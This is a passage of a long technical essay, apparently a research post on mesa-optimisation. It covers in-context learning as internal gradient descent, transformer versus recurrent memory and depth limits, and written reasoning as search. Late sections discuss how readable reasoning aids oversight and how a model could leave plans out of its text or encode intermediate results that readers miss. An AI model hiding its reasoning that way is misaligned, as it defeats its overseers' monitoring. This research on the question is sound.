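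After training the networks on sequences, the researchers gave them ordinary regression examples as a sequence of alternating inputs and targets. The networks improved with more examples, but less than they could have, because they paired every element with the next one, including each target with the following input. In the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, this adds the false example (2, 2) to the two real ones. The best fit to all three is $w = 14/9$, which predicts about 4.7 for a query of 3. The network competently pursues an objective that was right for its training data but is slightly wrong for the new task, much as the CoinRun agent did when the coin moved.

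### Layers with the optimiser built in

If a transformer uses many layers to approximate the best linear fit, a network with a layer that computes the fit directly should need fewer layers. The 2023 paper introduced such a layer, the mesa-layer. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed every other design the researchers tested on their sequences.

The original mesa-layer had to process a sequence one step at a time, which made training slow. A newer version by von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, can process many steps in parallel, and they used it in language models with up to a billion weights. The layer keeps both running matrices and computes

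$$G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t$$

where $\Lambda$ keeps the fit stable when there is little data. With $\Lambda = 0$, the worked example gives 10/5 × 3 = 6. The layer can also let older entries fade. It doesn't invert the matrix, but improves an approximate answer step by step with a standard algorithm called the conjugate gradient method. The researchers trained the largest model with 30 of these steps. When they let the layer stop as soon as its error was small enough, it needed only about nine on average and predicted text equally well.

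The billion-weight MesaNet had a lower average prediction error on ordinary text than the other recurrent designs in the comparison. Its error was about the same as a transformer's, but the transformer was better at recalling details from its input.

Related designs use simpler updates. DeltaNet takes one gradient step on the error for the newest input, which moves $w$ to 0.2 and then to 0.92 in the worked example. Longhorn also uses only the latest input, but minimises a loss on it. Titans adds momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next. Atlas fits a window of recent examples.

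Von Oswald and colleagues show that many recurrent layers can be described as learning from their input. Even plain linear attention can be described either as one gradient step on the squared error over all the examples, or as one step per example on a different objective, which improves as predictions point more in the same direction as the targets. Both descriptions give the same arithmetic, so the formula alone doesn't determine which objective the layer is optimising.

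In MesaNet, programmers wrote the optimiser, and training determines only the objectives, through the keys and values that each layer fits. It therefore isn't an example of training producing an optimiser unaided. Its good results are also only weak evidence that ordinary transformers optimise internally, because a layer that fits its input more accurately could improve predictions whether or not ordinary layers optimise.

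### From regression to language

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second, stronger claim is that weights trained on ordinary text do this for any well-defined task. The constructions and the small trained networks support only the first.

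Theoretical results don't show that language models learn in context by gradient descent either. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues showed that a transformer of the type they studied performs one step of gradient descent, adjusted for the shape of the data, when its weights are optimal for in-context regression. But language models train on text, where regression problems are rare.

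Shen and colleagues also compared the 2022 construction with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. This objection seems weak because, as the 2022 paper points out, only certain products of the matrices have to match, and a network that stores inputs and targets in different directions of its activations could do the same calculation without the zeros.

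Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples ignores their order because it adds up their gradients. The team gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders. Its predictions varied more across orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with methods that process examples in sequence. So LLaMA isn't doing exactly what gradient descent on those examples would do. It might still run some optimiser, because a network that pairs neighbouring tokens, as those trained on sequences do, would build a different training set for each order.

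Shen and colleagues then compared LLaMA's answers after reading examples in the prompt with its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples. In-context learning was usually more accurate and gave a different set of ten most likely words. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. They suggest that the model may be using the prompt to locate a task it has already learned. For example, a model fitted to a prompt that gives the capitals of France, England and Spain can't name the capital of Germany unless it already knows it.

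These tests don't settle the matter, because fine-tuning changes LLaMA's own weights, while the hypothesis is about a small model inside LLaMA. The researchers tried updating only part of a middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested such a model might be, but could not test every possible location. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

Even in regression, other algorithms may explain the results equally well. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes account of the error's curvature as well as its slope. In the worked example, the slope at $w = 0$ is −10 and the curvature is 5, so such a method can reach $w = 2$ in one step. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the two accounts partly overlap. Shen and colleagues mention another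 study, in which small transformers behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like the exact solution. All these methods end at the same best fit, so researchers have to compare intermediate results to tell them apart.

The same problem arises with language models. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an informal blog post, reports that a Llama model with 8 billion weights did surprisingly well at predicting the values of a nonlinear formula from 25 examples. The post treats this as a sign of internal optimisation. But on about half the tests, the model performed much like a method that needs no optimiser and just averages the most similar examples.

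Later work has extended the theory to softmax attention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product with a more flexible measure of similarity. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that research on standard transformers has mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs. It is much less clear what an internal training set would contain when the prompt is an instruction or a story.

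### An error signal in a large language model

Better evidence from a large pretrained model comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They looked for temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning that corrects the estimated value of an action after each step. If $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next situation, the error is

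$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player values going left at 2, gets no immediate reward, and arrives in a room whose best action is worth 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. A learning rate of 0.2 then raises the estimate for going left by 0.5, from 2 to 2.5.

The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 played a two-step game through text. It chose left or right to enter one of two rooms, then chose again to receive a reward. It often learned the best choices within 30 rounds, while the 8-billion-weight version stayed at about chance. A Q-learning model, which learns from errors in its reward predictions, fitted the larger model's choices better than a version that ignored future rewards.

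The researchers examined Llama with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. It rose sharply when the rewards or the rooms changed unexpectedly. When the researchers set it to zero, Llama played significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's.

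Llama also predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a five-by-five grid, more accurately when the prompt showed the agent's true rewards than when it showed random ones. Four features correlated with the agent's errors at 0.75 or higher. Removing them made the predictions clearly worse, while removing control features had little effect. The researchers found similar signals when Llama only had to predict a random walk through a network of points, with no rewards.

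The interventions make this stronger evidence than a match in behaviour, and nobody had trained Llama to do reinforcement learning in its activations. But a correlation of 0.58 means the feature shares only about a third of its variance with the error. The controls also leave some doubt, since a feature unrelated to the error might not matter for the task at all. The results suggest that Llama computes something like a prediction error and uses it to learn from the prompt, though they don't show that it fits an internal model by gradient descent.

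### Selection or control

A transformer that ran gradient descent on its activations would probably meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser, since it would be searching over possible weights for an internal model. This search would also count as selection under Demski's offline criterion, because only the last estimate of those weights affects the prediction.

In operation, though, the process looks more like control. It holds one estimate and moves it in the direction given by the error, like Flint's program for the square root of two. In the worked example, $w$ goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5, and the network doesn't check that 1.5 is better than 1 before adopting it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step would take $w$ from 0 to 5, which is further from the right value of 2, and the procedure would not reject that step. A single linear layer starting from zero doesn't need to calculate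 an error, because its errors are the targets with the sign reversed.

Such a network is a mesa-learner but not a mesa-searcher, because it doesn't compare options. Llama could also play the two-room game without search. It may compare the values of left and right, but Q-learning is model-free, so it could compute those values without predicting where each choice leads.

The regression networks' internal objective is to fit a model to the data in their input, which also differs from the kind of objective that makes search worrying. If the networks choose among options at all, the options are settings of that model. Such an optimiser could give a planner an accurate model of new surroundings, but the network would still need another mechanism to choose actions by their consequences.

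## Transformers and recurrent networks: memory and serial steps

Botvinick's group found a second learning algorithm in recurrent networks, whereas GPT-3 has no hidden state. In August 2020, Demski saw little reason to count this lack of recurrence against GPT-3. It improved with examples, even though a network whose activations don't last from one step to the next seems to have much less room for a mesa-learner.

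Botvinick's group had claimed less about recurrence than the dispute suggested. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) call their three conditions, one of which is recurrence, "sufficient" for a second learning algorithm to emerge. This leaves open whether one could emerge without recurrence. Scholl's post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, described recurrence more loosely as the system "having memory". DeepMind (2018) explained that recurrent networks suit this research because they can take in past actions and observations and use them later. A transformer can also consult its past inputs, but the group hadn't tested networks without recurrence. All of its 2016 experiments used an LSTM, a common recurrent design, and Wang and colleagues said that comparing architectures was outside their scope.

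### Recomputing the hidden state

A commenter under Demski's post argued that there is no real difference between a history and a recurrence. If $f$ is a recurrent network's update rule, its hidden state after three inputs is

$$h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$$

The recurrent network's hidden state $h_3$ depends only on the inputs and the fixed starting state. It is usually a lossy function of the inputs, because different histories can lead to the same hidden state. A transformer has access to the whole history, so if it is large and deep enough it can compute $h_3$ and then do what the recurrent network would do. On this view, a recurrent network learns "horizontally", by updating its state token by token, and a transformer does the same work "vertically", through its layers. The commenter added that GPT-3 with a context window of one token would be as limited as a recurrent network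 without a hidden state.

This argument works well for the bandit agents. Suppose machine A has paid out on three of its last four pulls. An attention layer can weight those four pulls equally and average their results, which gives 3/4 in one step. The order of the pulls doesn't affect the average, so the transformer doesn't have to process them one after another.

The argument depends heavily on the transformer being deep enough. A recurrent network that has read 1,000 tokens has applied $f$ 1,000 times in sequence. A transformer with 50 layers can't copy those steps one by one, so it has to find a shortcut like the average above. Some functions have no known shortcut. Another commenter agreed that histories and hidden states are equivalent for unbounded agents but argued that they aren't for realistic ones, using the example of a game based on a one-way function in which a player's random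 choices matter.

Another remark in the discussion was that GPT-3 does not control its history, whereas a recurrent network controls its own memory. This is true of a prompt someone else wrote, but less true of text GPT-3 has generated, because that text becomes part of its history and can affect everything it writes afterwards.

### What a fixed memory can hold

A hidden state of $m$ bits can take at most $2^m$ values. A 10-bit state, for example, has 1,024 possible values, but there are 8,192 strings of 13 binary digits. If a recurrent network with a 10-bit state always gives the same output from the same state, it can produce at most 1,024 different outputs after reading such a string, so it can copy at most one in eight of the strings correctly.

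Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the general version. If $|S|$ is the number of possible states and the strings are random sequences of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$, the share of strings that the network copies wrongly is at least

$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

More weights or more computation per step don't help, because the proof counts only what the network can carry forward from its input.

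Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that can copy very long strings. At each step, it takes the last few letters it has written, finds the same letters in the input and outputs the letter that follows them there. This goes wrong if those letters occur twice with different continuations. In "banana", for example, the first "na" is followed by "n" and the second by the end of the word. Matching on more letters makes such repeats rarer. For random strings of 300 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, their bound on the error is below 1% when the match uses five letters.

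They then trained transformers and Mamba, a newer design with a fixed-size state, to copy strings of up to 300 letters, using models with about 160 million weights each. The transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the best model with a fixed state. The largest LSTM the researchers managed to train, with about 40 million weights, never learned to copy strings that long. In another test, they trained every model on strings of up to 50 tokens until it copied them perfectly. As the strings grew beyond that length, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while that of the transformers declined gradually.

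Lack of space doesn't explain these failures. The researchers estimated that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Training had evidently not taught the recurrent models to use their memory as a general store.

The weakness also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave such models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. Pythia, a family of transformers, did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba was better at predicting text on average. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 models and found a similar gap between those using attention and those using gated convolutions, another substitute for attention that needs less computation. Differences in recalling something mentioned earlier in the text explained 82% of the gap in prediction quality. On a test of such recall, an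 attention model with 70 million weights beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

How much this matters for a mesa-learner depends on whether a short summary of its input is enough for the task. In the 20-pull bandit described earlier, it takes 38 bits to distinguish the 275 billion possible histories of 19 pulls. But a player needs only the counts, and the 1,540 possible sets of counts fit into 11 bits, so a small recurrent network loses nothing important by forgetting the rest. The phone book has no such summary, because the question could be about anyone in it. If the question came before the phone book, the network would only have to remember one name and detect it when it appeared.

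Transformers recall earlier text better than recurrent networks do, but they need more memory as the text gets longer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculated the memory each layer needs in a model with about 7 billion weights. At 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer needs 512 mebibytes, and a version that shares some of its stored keys and values needs 128. The recurrent layer they used needs about 1 mebibyte at any length. Linear attention, which can be written as a recurrent network, also has a state of fixed size. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives that size as $d^2 + d$ numbers for a head of dimension $d$, or 16,512 if $d$ is 128.

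### What a fixed number of layers can do

In a transformer, each layer's output feeds only later layers, at the same token and at later ones. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps can lead to a single output. A longer input adds parallel calculations but doesn't raise this limit.

Suppose five balls are in positions 1 to 5, and a text describes a series of swaps. If the balls in positions 1 and 2 are swapped and then those in positions 2 and 3, the ball that started in position 1 ends in position 3. In the opposite order, it ends in position 2. Five balls have only 120 arrangements, so 7 bits are enough to store the current one, and a classic recurrent network can update it after every swap. The task is hard for a transformer because it requires many ordered updates. It requires very little memory, unlike the phone book, which is hard for a recurrent network because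 it requires a lot.

Theorists describe the difficulty with two circuit classes, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs. In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC¹ includes everything in TC⁰, and most researchers think it also includes problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved this.

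*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) builds on an earlier proof that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the precision of each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking five balls through a sequence of swaps is NC¹-complete, so any problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. If a fixed transformer could track the balls through sequences of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same. The limit on tracking therefore depends on the unproven conjecture that they differ.

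With four balls or fewer, order still matters, but the problem splits into stages where it doesn't, and each stage is much like counting. Five is the smallest number for which this fails. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as its model problem because any other state-tracking task in the class can be turned into a permutation problem with five or more objects.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that following a chess game is just as hard when each move is written only as a starting square and a target square. This matters for mesa-search because a network that evaluates a plan by its consequences has to work out the position the plan leads to. If it does this in one forward pass, the number of layers may limit how long its plans can be, even if it can consider many plans at once.

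### Recurrent networks with the same limit

Classic recurrent networks are slow to train because the steps have to run one after another. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba avoid this by using a linear update:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

Starting from zero, the state after three inputs is

$$h_3 = B_3x_3 + A_3B_2x_2 + A_3A_2B_1x_1$$

A computer can calculate the three terms at the same time and then add them. In S4 the matrix $A$ is the same at every step. In Mamba it depends on the input but is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the state separately. Merrill and colleagues prove that circuits of fixed depth can compute the necessary products in both cases, which puts these models in TC⁰ along with transformers. Because a computer can run their steps in parallel, these models are fast to train but lack the advantage of recurrence in this respect.

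The experiments agree with the proof. Neither transformers nor the state-space models S4 and Mamba learned to compose permutations with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network learned to do so with one. To check that the problem's structure was responsible for the failures, the experiments compared three sets of 60 operations each, only one of which was of the hard kind. The transformers and state-space models also did worse than recurrent networks on easier problems, where the proof does not predict failure.

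A diagonal matrix can't swap two items in memory because nothing moves from one place to another. Merrill and colleagues found that a less restricted matrix that depends on the input removes the limit, and that a model with one layer of this kind learned to compose permutations. The recurrent layer in *Olmo Hybrid*, a version of Gated DeltaNet, has a suitable update:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

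Here $S$ is the memory, $k$ and $v$ are the key and value for the new token, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers between 0 and 1. Take $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as very close to 1, add no new value, and let $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The matrix in brackets is then

$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by this matrix swaps the two columns of the memory, so a swap takes one update. The original Gated DeltaNet lacks the factor of 2, so every entry of the matrix would be 1/2. Both columns would then hold the average of the two items, and no later step could separate them.

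Demski asked in 2020 whether a network had recurrence. These results suggest that what the recurrent update can do matters more.

### How many layers are enough

The limit on transformers concerns inputs of unlimited length, but real inputs are finite. A transformer can shorten the chain of steps by combining neighbouring swaps. Given eight swaps, it can work out the joint effect of each pair, then combine the four results into two and the two into one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. Each additional round doubles the number of swaps it can handle.

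Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this idea to calculate what a transformer can do with a given number of layers. With 32 layers, it can recognise any regular language (one that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading the input once) in strings of up to 107 symbols. With 80 layers, it can do so up to about 440,000 symbols, so each doubling of the length takes four more layers. For deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers for 2.1 billion.

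Widening the network is a poor substitute for adding layers, since the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, the number of layers that transformers needed to learn hard regular languages closely matched the theory.

Language models do far worse than these figures allow. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested two models from the Qwen family on permutations of five items, without letting them write out their reasoning. The smaller one, with 0.8 billion weights, gave the right state in 296 of 299 cases after one event and in 2 of 299 after two. The larger one, with 27 billion weights, was right in 3 of 100 cases after two events. It usually copied the latest event as if that were the new state.

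Two events are far below the limit for a network of ordinary depth, so circuit theory can't explain these failures. Lee makes the same point about errors on short inputs. Lee trained a small selector to identify each event from the frozen smaller model's activations, and a separate program combined the events using a table. This system read every event correctly in 299 sequences of 43,687 events each. On new sequences and another machine, it succeeded in 298 of 299. The smaller model's activations therefore contained the information it needed, but the model had not learned to combine that information. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the selector learned from labelled examples of events while the unaided models had only instructions. Lee also works for the company that developed the method.

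Graph problems show a similar gap. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), leading language models can be almost perfect on small graphs, but the transformers Saparov and colleagues trained had more trouble as the graphs grew.

### Hybrid models

In 2020 one commenter expected future large language models to have more recurrence than GPT-3. Several recent models do, including Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H, which mix recurrent layers with attention. Lee's smaller model is from the Qwen 3.5 family, so these hybrids can also fail after two events. Its recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet without the factor that makes exact swaps possible.

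In theory, a hybrid can do more than either of its parts. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes a task called state-based recall. Suppose a text lists many people's phone numbers, describes a long series of room swaps among five of them, and then asks for the number of whoever is now in room 3. The model has to track the swaps to find out who that is, then look up that person's number. Under the usual assumptions, a hybrid can solve this task for inputs of every length, but neither a pure transformer nor a pure Gated DeltaNet can.

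*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) considers very small hybrids and questions that need two lookups, such as finding a person's employer and then the employer's address. A single attention layer without recurrence provably needs a size that grows at least in proportion to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the size of the tables. For one attention layer combined with recurrent layers, the proven minimum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constant factors, these minimums are about 130,000 and 100 for tables of 10,000 entries. The lower minimum is consistent with recurrence helping, but nobody has shown that a hybrid that small would be enough.

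The best large-scale comparison is *Olmo Hybrid*. Merrill, Li and colleagues took Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. They kept most other things the same and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens.

On RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, the two models scored as follows:

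| | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, same method for long texts | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, newer method for long texts | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The hybrid was slightly worse on short texts and clearly better on long ones. Part of its advantage in the last row comes from the newer method, which the researchers didn't apply to Olmo 3.

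It is less clear that the ability to track states explains the gains. The theory predicts that the hybrid should be better at evaluating code, but after the main phase of training it scored 17.1 on code and Olmo 3 scored 19.6. After further training, the hybrid led by less than a point. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious why solving certain formal problems should help on a test like MMLU, and they offer a separate theoretical argument that more expressive designs learn more efficiently in general.

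### Learning in context with either design

Recurrent networks can learn both regression and bandit tasks in context. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) trained LSTMs on linear and nonlinear regression and on bandit tasks in which extra information helps predict the rewards. The trained LSTMs picked up almost all of a task's structure at once, as an ideal Bayesian learner would, whereas ordinary neural networks, which learn by changing their weights, pick it up in stages.

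Linear regression suits a recurrent network because a few running totals are enough to find the best fit. Classifying a new picture by comparing it with every earlier one requires keeping all of them, which a recurrent network with a small state couldn't do for long. Attention makes similar comparisons by design, so one would expect transformers to have a larger advantage on such tasks than on simple regression.

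Memory also seems to affect how general the learning is. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, describes transformers trained to learn in context that first memorised their training tasks, then identified which known task an input belonged to, and finally learned new tasks in general. These stages closely match Demski's distinction between task location and true mesa-learning. Kirsch names memory capacity, meaning the size of the state rather than the number of weights, as one of the crucial ingredients. He also built recurrent networks that carry out gradient descent in their activations, so this kind of learning isn't restricted to transformers.

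In reinforcement learning, a recurrent agent's hidden state may contain little more than a belief about which task it faces. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) compared such an agent with one that had no means of running a learning algorithm. Both learned to look for a goal in their first episode and go straight to it in the second, and both averaged 15.5 steps by the end of training. If the hidden state is such a belief, it is a function of the history, and a transformer could in principle compute it too. This supports the commenter who saw no real difference between transformers and recurrent networks, at least for tasks with a simple set of possibilities.

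Transformers and recurrent networks differ in how much they can remember, how many dependent steps they can take, and what they learn in training to do with both. None of this suggests that mesa-learning is limited to one architecture.

### Writing out the steps

A transformer can get more serial steps by generating tokens. Each token it produces enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so a result from the last layer can affect every layer of the next pass. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run through up to 32,000 layers in sequence. However, each token passes on very little information, at most about 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

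The content of the text is essential because if a model writes the same row of dots for every problem, the dots give it more room for parallel calculation but carry no result from the last layer back to the first.

In Lee's experiments, writing out its reasoning raised the 27-billion-weight model's score after two events from 3 of 100 cases to 96 of 100. The model made no mistakes with 8, 16 or 32 events, and wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per event. It tracked every state correctly in 23 of 25 cases with 64 events, but in only 1 of 4 with 256 events.

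Lee also gave ten models lists of up to 1,000 room swaps among five people. With 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five problems by reasoning alone. Two other models solved four, and the remaining five solved at most one. One of the five lists happened to return everyone to their starting room, so a model could solve that one by answering that nobody had moved. The median number of reasoning tokens grew with the number of swaps:

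| Swaps | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,092 | 2,389 |
| 300 | 9,037 | 8,169 |
| 1,000 | 27,661 | 15,534 |

Sonnet used about 30 tokens per swap at every length. This fits the theoretical result that a number of written steps proportional to the input's length is enough to recognise any regular language. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the number must grow faster than the logarithm of the length, so adding written steps is less efficient than adding layers. Sol's smaller increase in tokens between 300 and 1,000 swaps suggests that it wrote more compactly, but the evidence is thin because there were only five problems at each length.

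Tracking swaps isn't search, because there is only one sequence to follow. But written steps also make search easier, because a reasoning model can propose an approach, work out where it leads, reject it and return to an earlier point. Suppose a route has ten two-way forks in a row, and the wrong branch at each fork ends after one step. A model that guesses a complete route has one chance in 1,024 of being right, but one that goes back whenever it finds a branch blocked takes at most ten wrong turns.

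Sampling many short answers doesn't provide the same benefit, since none of them can use the results of another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues from graph problems that one long chain of reasoning can be worth exponentially many short ones. Researchers commonly conjecture that circuits of fixed depth can't decide whether two points in a graph are connected, so a transformer probably can't do it directly for graphs of every size.

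### Loops and continuous thoughts

Developers can also add serial steps without having the model generate text. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions have this form, and the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Looping removes the obstacle to internal search that NicholasKees and janus pointed out, because the network can learn an evaluation procedure once and apply it repeatedly, as the Sokoban network does.

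Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected is a simple kind of search, because it requires exploring many routes, most of which lead nowhere. A looped transformer can provably explore them all in parallel within its activations, but the proof doesn't show how often training would produce such a search.

With continuous thoughts, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a token. This adds serial steps just as writing tokens does, but can pass on much more information. A list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for about 65,000 bits, compared with about 16 for a token.

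The extra capacity could let a model search breadth-first. Suppose point A leads to B and C, B leads to D, C leads to E, and the goal is E. A model that reasons in text has to name one point at a time. It might write A, B, D, reach a dead end, and go back to try C and E. A continuous thought could instead be the sum of the activations for B and C, and the next thought the sum of those for D and E. The model would then reach the goal in two steps without choosing a branch.

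To confirm that a trained model did this, researchers would have to find both branches in the same thought and show that removing one stops the model from reaching the points beyond it. Finding a mixture of activations wouldn't be enough, because a model uncertain between B and C could produce the same mixture without following either. Such mixtures also become harder to read as the number of branches grows, because the activations for different points start to overlap.

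### Search in visible text

A model that generates options only in the text it writes may not be a mesa-searcher, because no single forward pass needs to contain a search. Each pass might apply a learned rule for what to write next. But the model and its text together generate options, evaluate them and choose one. Someone who plans a route on paper is still searching, and in Wentworth's terms they are searching in a map, because they haven't yet gone anywhere. Assessments of what an AI system can do should count written search as the system's own, because a planner that finds a way around several safeguards is just as dangerous if it worked out the plan in writing.

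Whether a model searches in written text or in its activations still matters for oversight, because people can read and edit text far more easily. If a model writes down three plans and picks one, researchers can alter its written assessment of the winning plan and see whether it switches to another. With internal search, they would first have to find out how the activations represent the plans.

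The text is a more reliable record of the model's reasoning when the model relies on it more. When a task takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows, the intermediate results have to go through the text in some form. Lee's 27-billion-weight model clearly depended on its text, since it almost always failed without it. If a model can do a task in a single pass, it may have computed the answer before it writes the explanation, and the explanation may have no effect on the answer.

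Even text that a model relies on can omit part of the model's computation. In Anthropic's rhyming experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had two possible rhymes active before it wrote the second line, and only one of them appeared in the text. A model could similarly compare plans and write down only the one it chose. The theory requires the text to carry the intermediate results, but not in plain language, so a model could encode them in a way that a human reader would miss.

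Developers' settings and statistics are of limited help. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna still produced a median of 3,431 reasoning tokens per 1,000-swap document when Lee asked it to list the swaps in each one. So a low setting doesn't guarantee that a model answers without reasoning. The number of tokens measures how much a model wrote, but not whether it compared alternatives or whether the text affected its answer. Looped layers and continuous thoughts leave even less to check, since they can add many serial steps without producing any text.

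## Randomness, determinism and private memory

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, usually because its output is sampled at random. For a given text, a standard transformer computes the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding differences. Only the sampling step is random, and each choice it makes appears in the text. Commenters on Demski's 2020 post argued about whether a recurrent network gains anything by making a random choice and keeping it out of the text.

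A network's computation is random if two runs on the same input can produce different activations. Its output is sampled if a random draw turns its probabilities into a token or an action. It has private memory if it carries information between steps that nobody could feasibly compute from the visible history. A system can have one of these properties without the others:

| System | Random computation | Sampled output | Private memory |
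|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that always writes the most probable token | no | no | no |
| Language model with sampling | no | yes | no |
| Recurrent agent that samples its actions and then observes them | no | yes | no |
| Recurrent network that receives unrecorded noise at every step | yes | either | possible |

The third row covers agents like the bandit players. Their hidden state isn't part of the visible history, but anyone with the weights can compute it from the record of actions and rewards.

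### What randomness adds to search

Search needs none of these properties. An exhaustive search goes through the options in a fixed order and always returns the same answer. The tree search in a chess program can be just as predictable, because the rules determine which replies are possible and a fixed formula scores the resulting positions.

Random numbers help when there are too many options to check. Suppose 10,000 out of a million plans work. A search that draws plans at random needs about 100 draws on average, and 300 draws find a working plan with a probability of about 95%. A search that goes through the plans in order may be quicker, but if all the working plans are at the end of the list, it tries 990,000 plans that fail before it finds one. Similarly, when developers have a language model write sixteen answers and keep the best, the answers differ because each token is sampled.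 A model that always wrote the most probable token would produce the same answer sixteen times.

Even these searches don't need true randomness. Computers normally generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the search exactly.

Predictability matters more against an opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player loses to anyone who can predict their next move. A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 wins, loses and draws equally often on average, whatever the opponent does. A search can work out these probabilities without randomness, but the player must then use them to choose moves in a way the opponent can't predict.

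### The one-way-function game

A rock-paper-scissors player can forget their random draw after using it, but a commenter under Demski's post devised a game in which the player has to remember it. Player A secretly writes an $n$-bit string $x$. Player B then announces an $n$-bit string $y$, and then another string $z$. Both players know a function $f$. If $f(z) \neq y$, A gets the full reward of 1. If $f(z) = y$, A's reward is the fraction of bits on which $x$ and $z$ agree. B's goal is to minimize A's reward.

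The function $f$ is one-way, meaning it is easy to compute but hard to invert. An efficient algorithm can compute $f(z)$ for every $z$, but any efficient algorithm given only $f(z)$ for a random $z$ has a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Negligible means that, for every positive $k$, the chance is below $1/n^k$ once $n$ is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of cryptography depends on them.

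B should draw $z$ at random before announcing anything, compute $y = f(z)$, announce $y$, remember $z$, and announce $z$ at the end. Since $f(z) = y$, A gets only the share of matching bits. Each bit of $z$ matches the corresponding bit of $x$ with probability 1/2, so A's expected reward is
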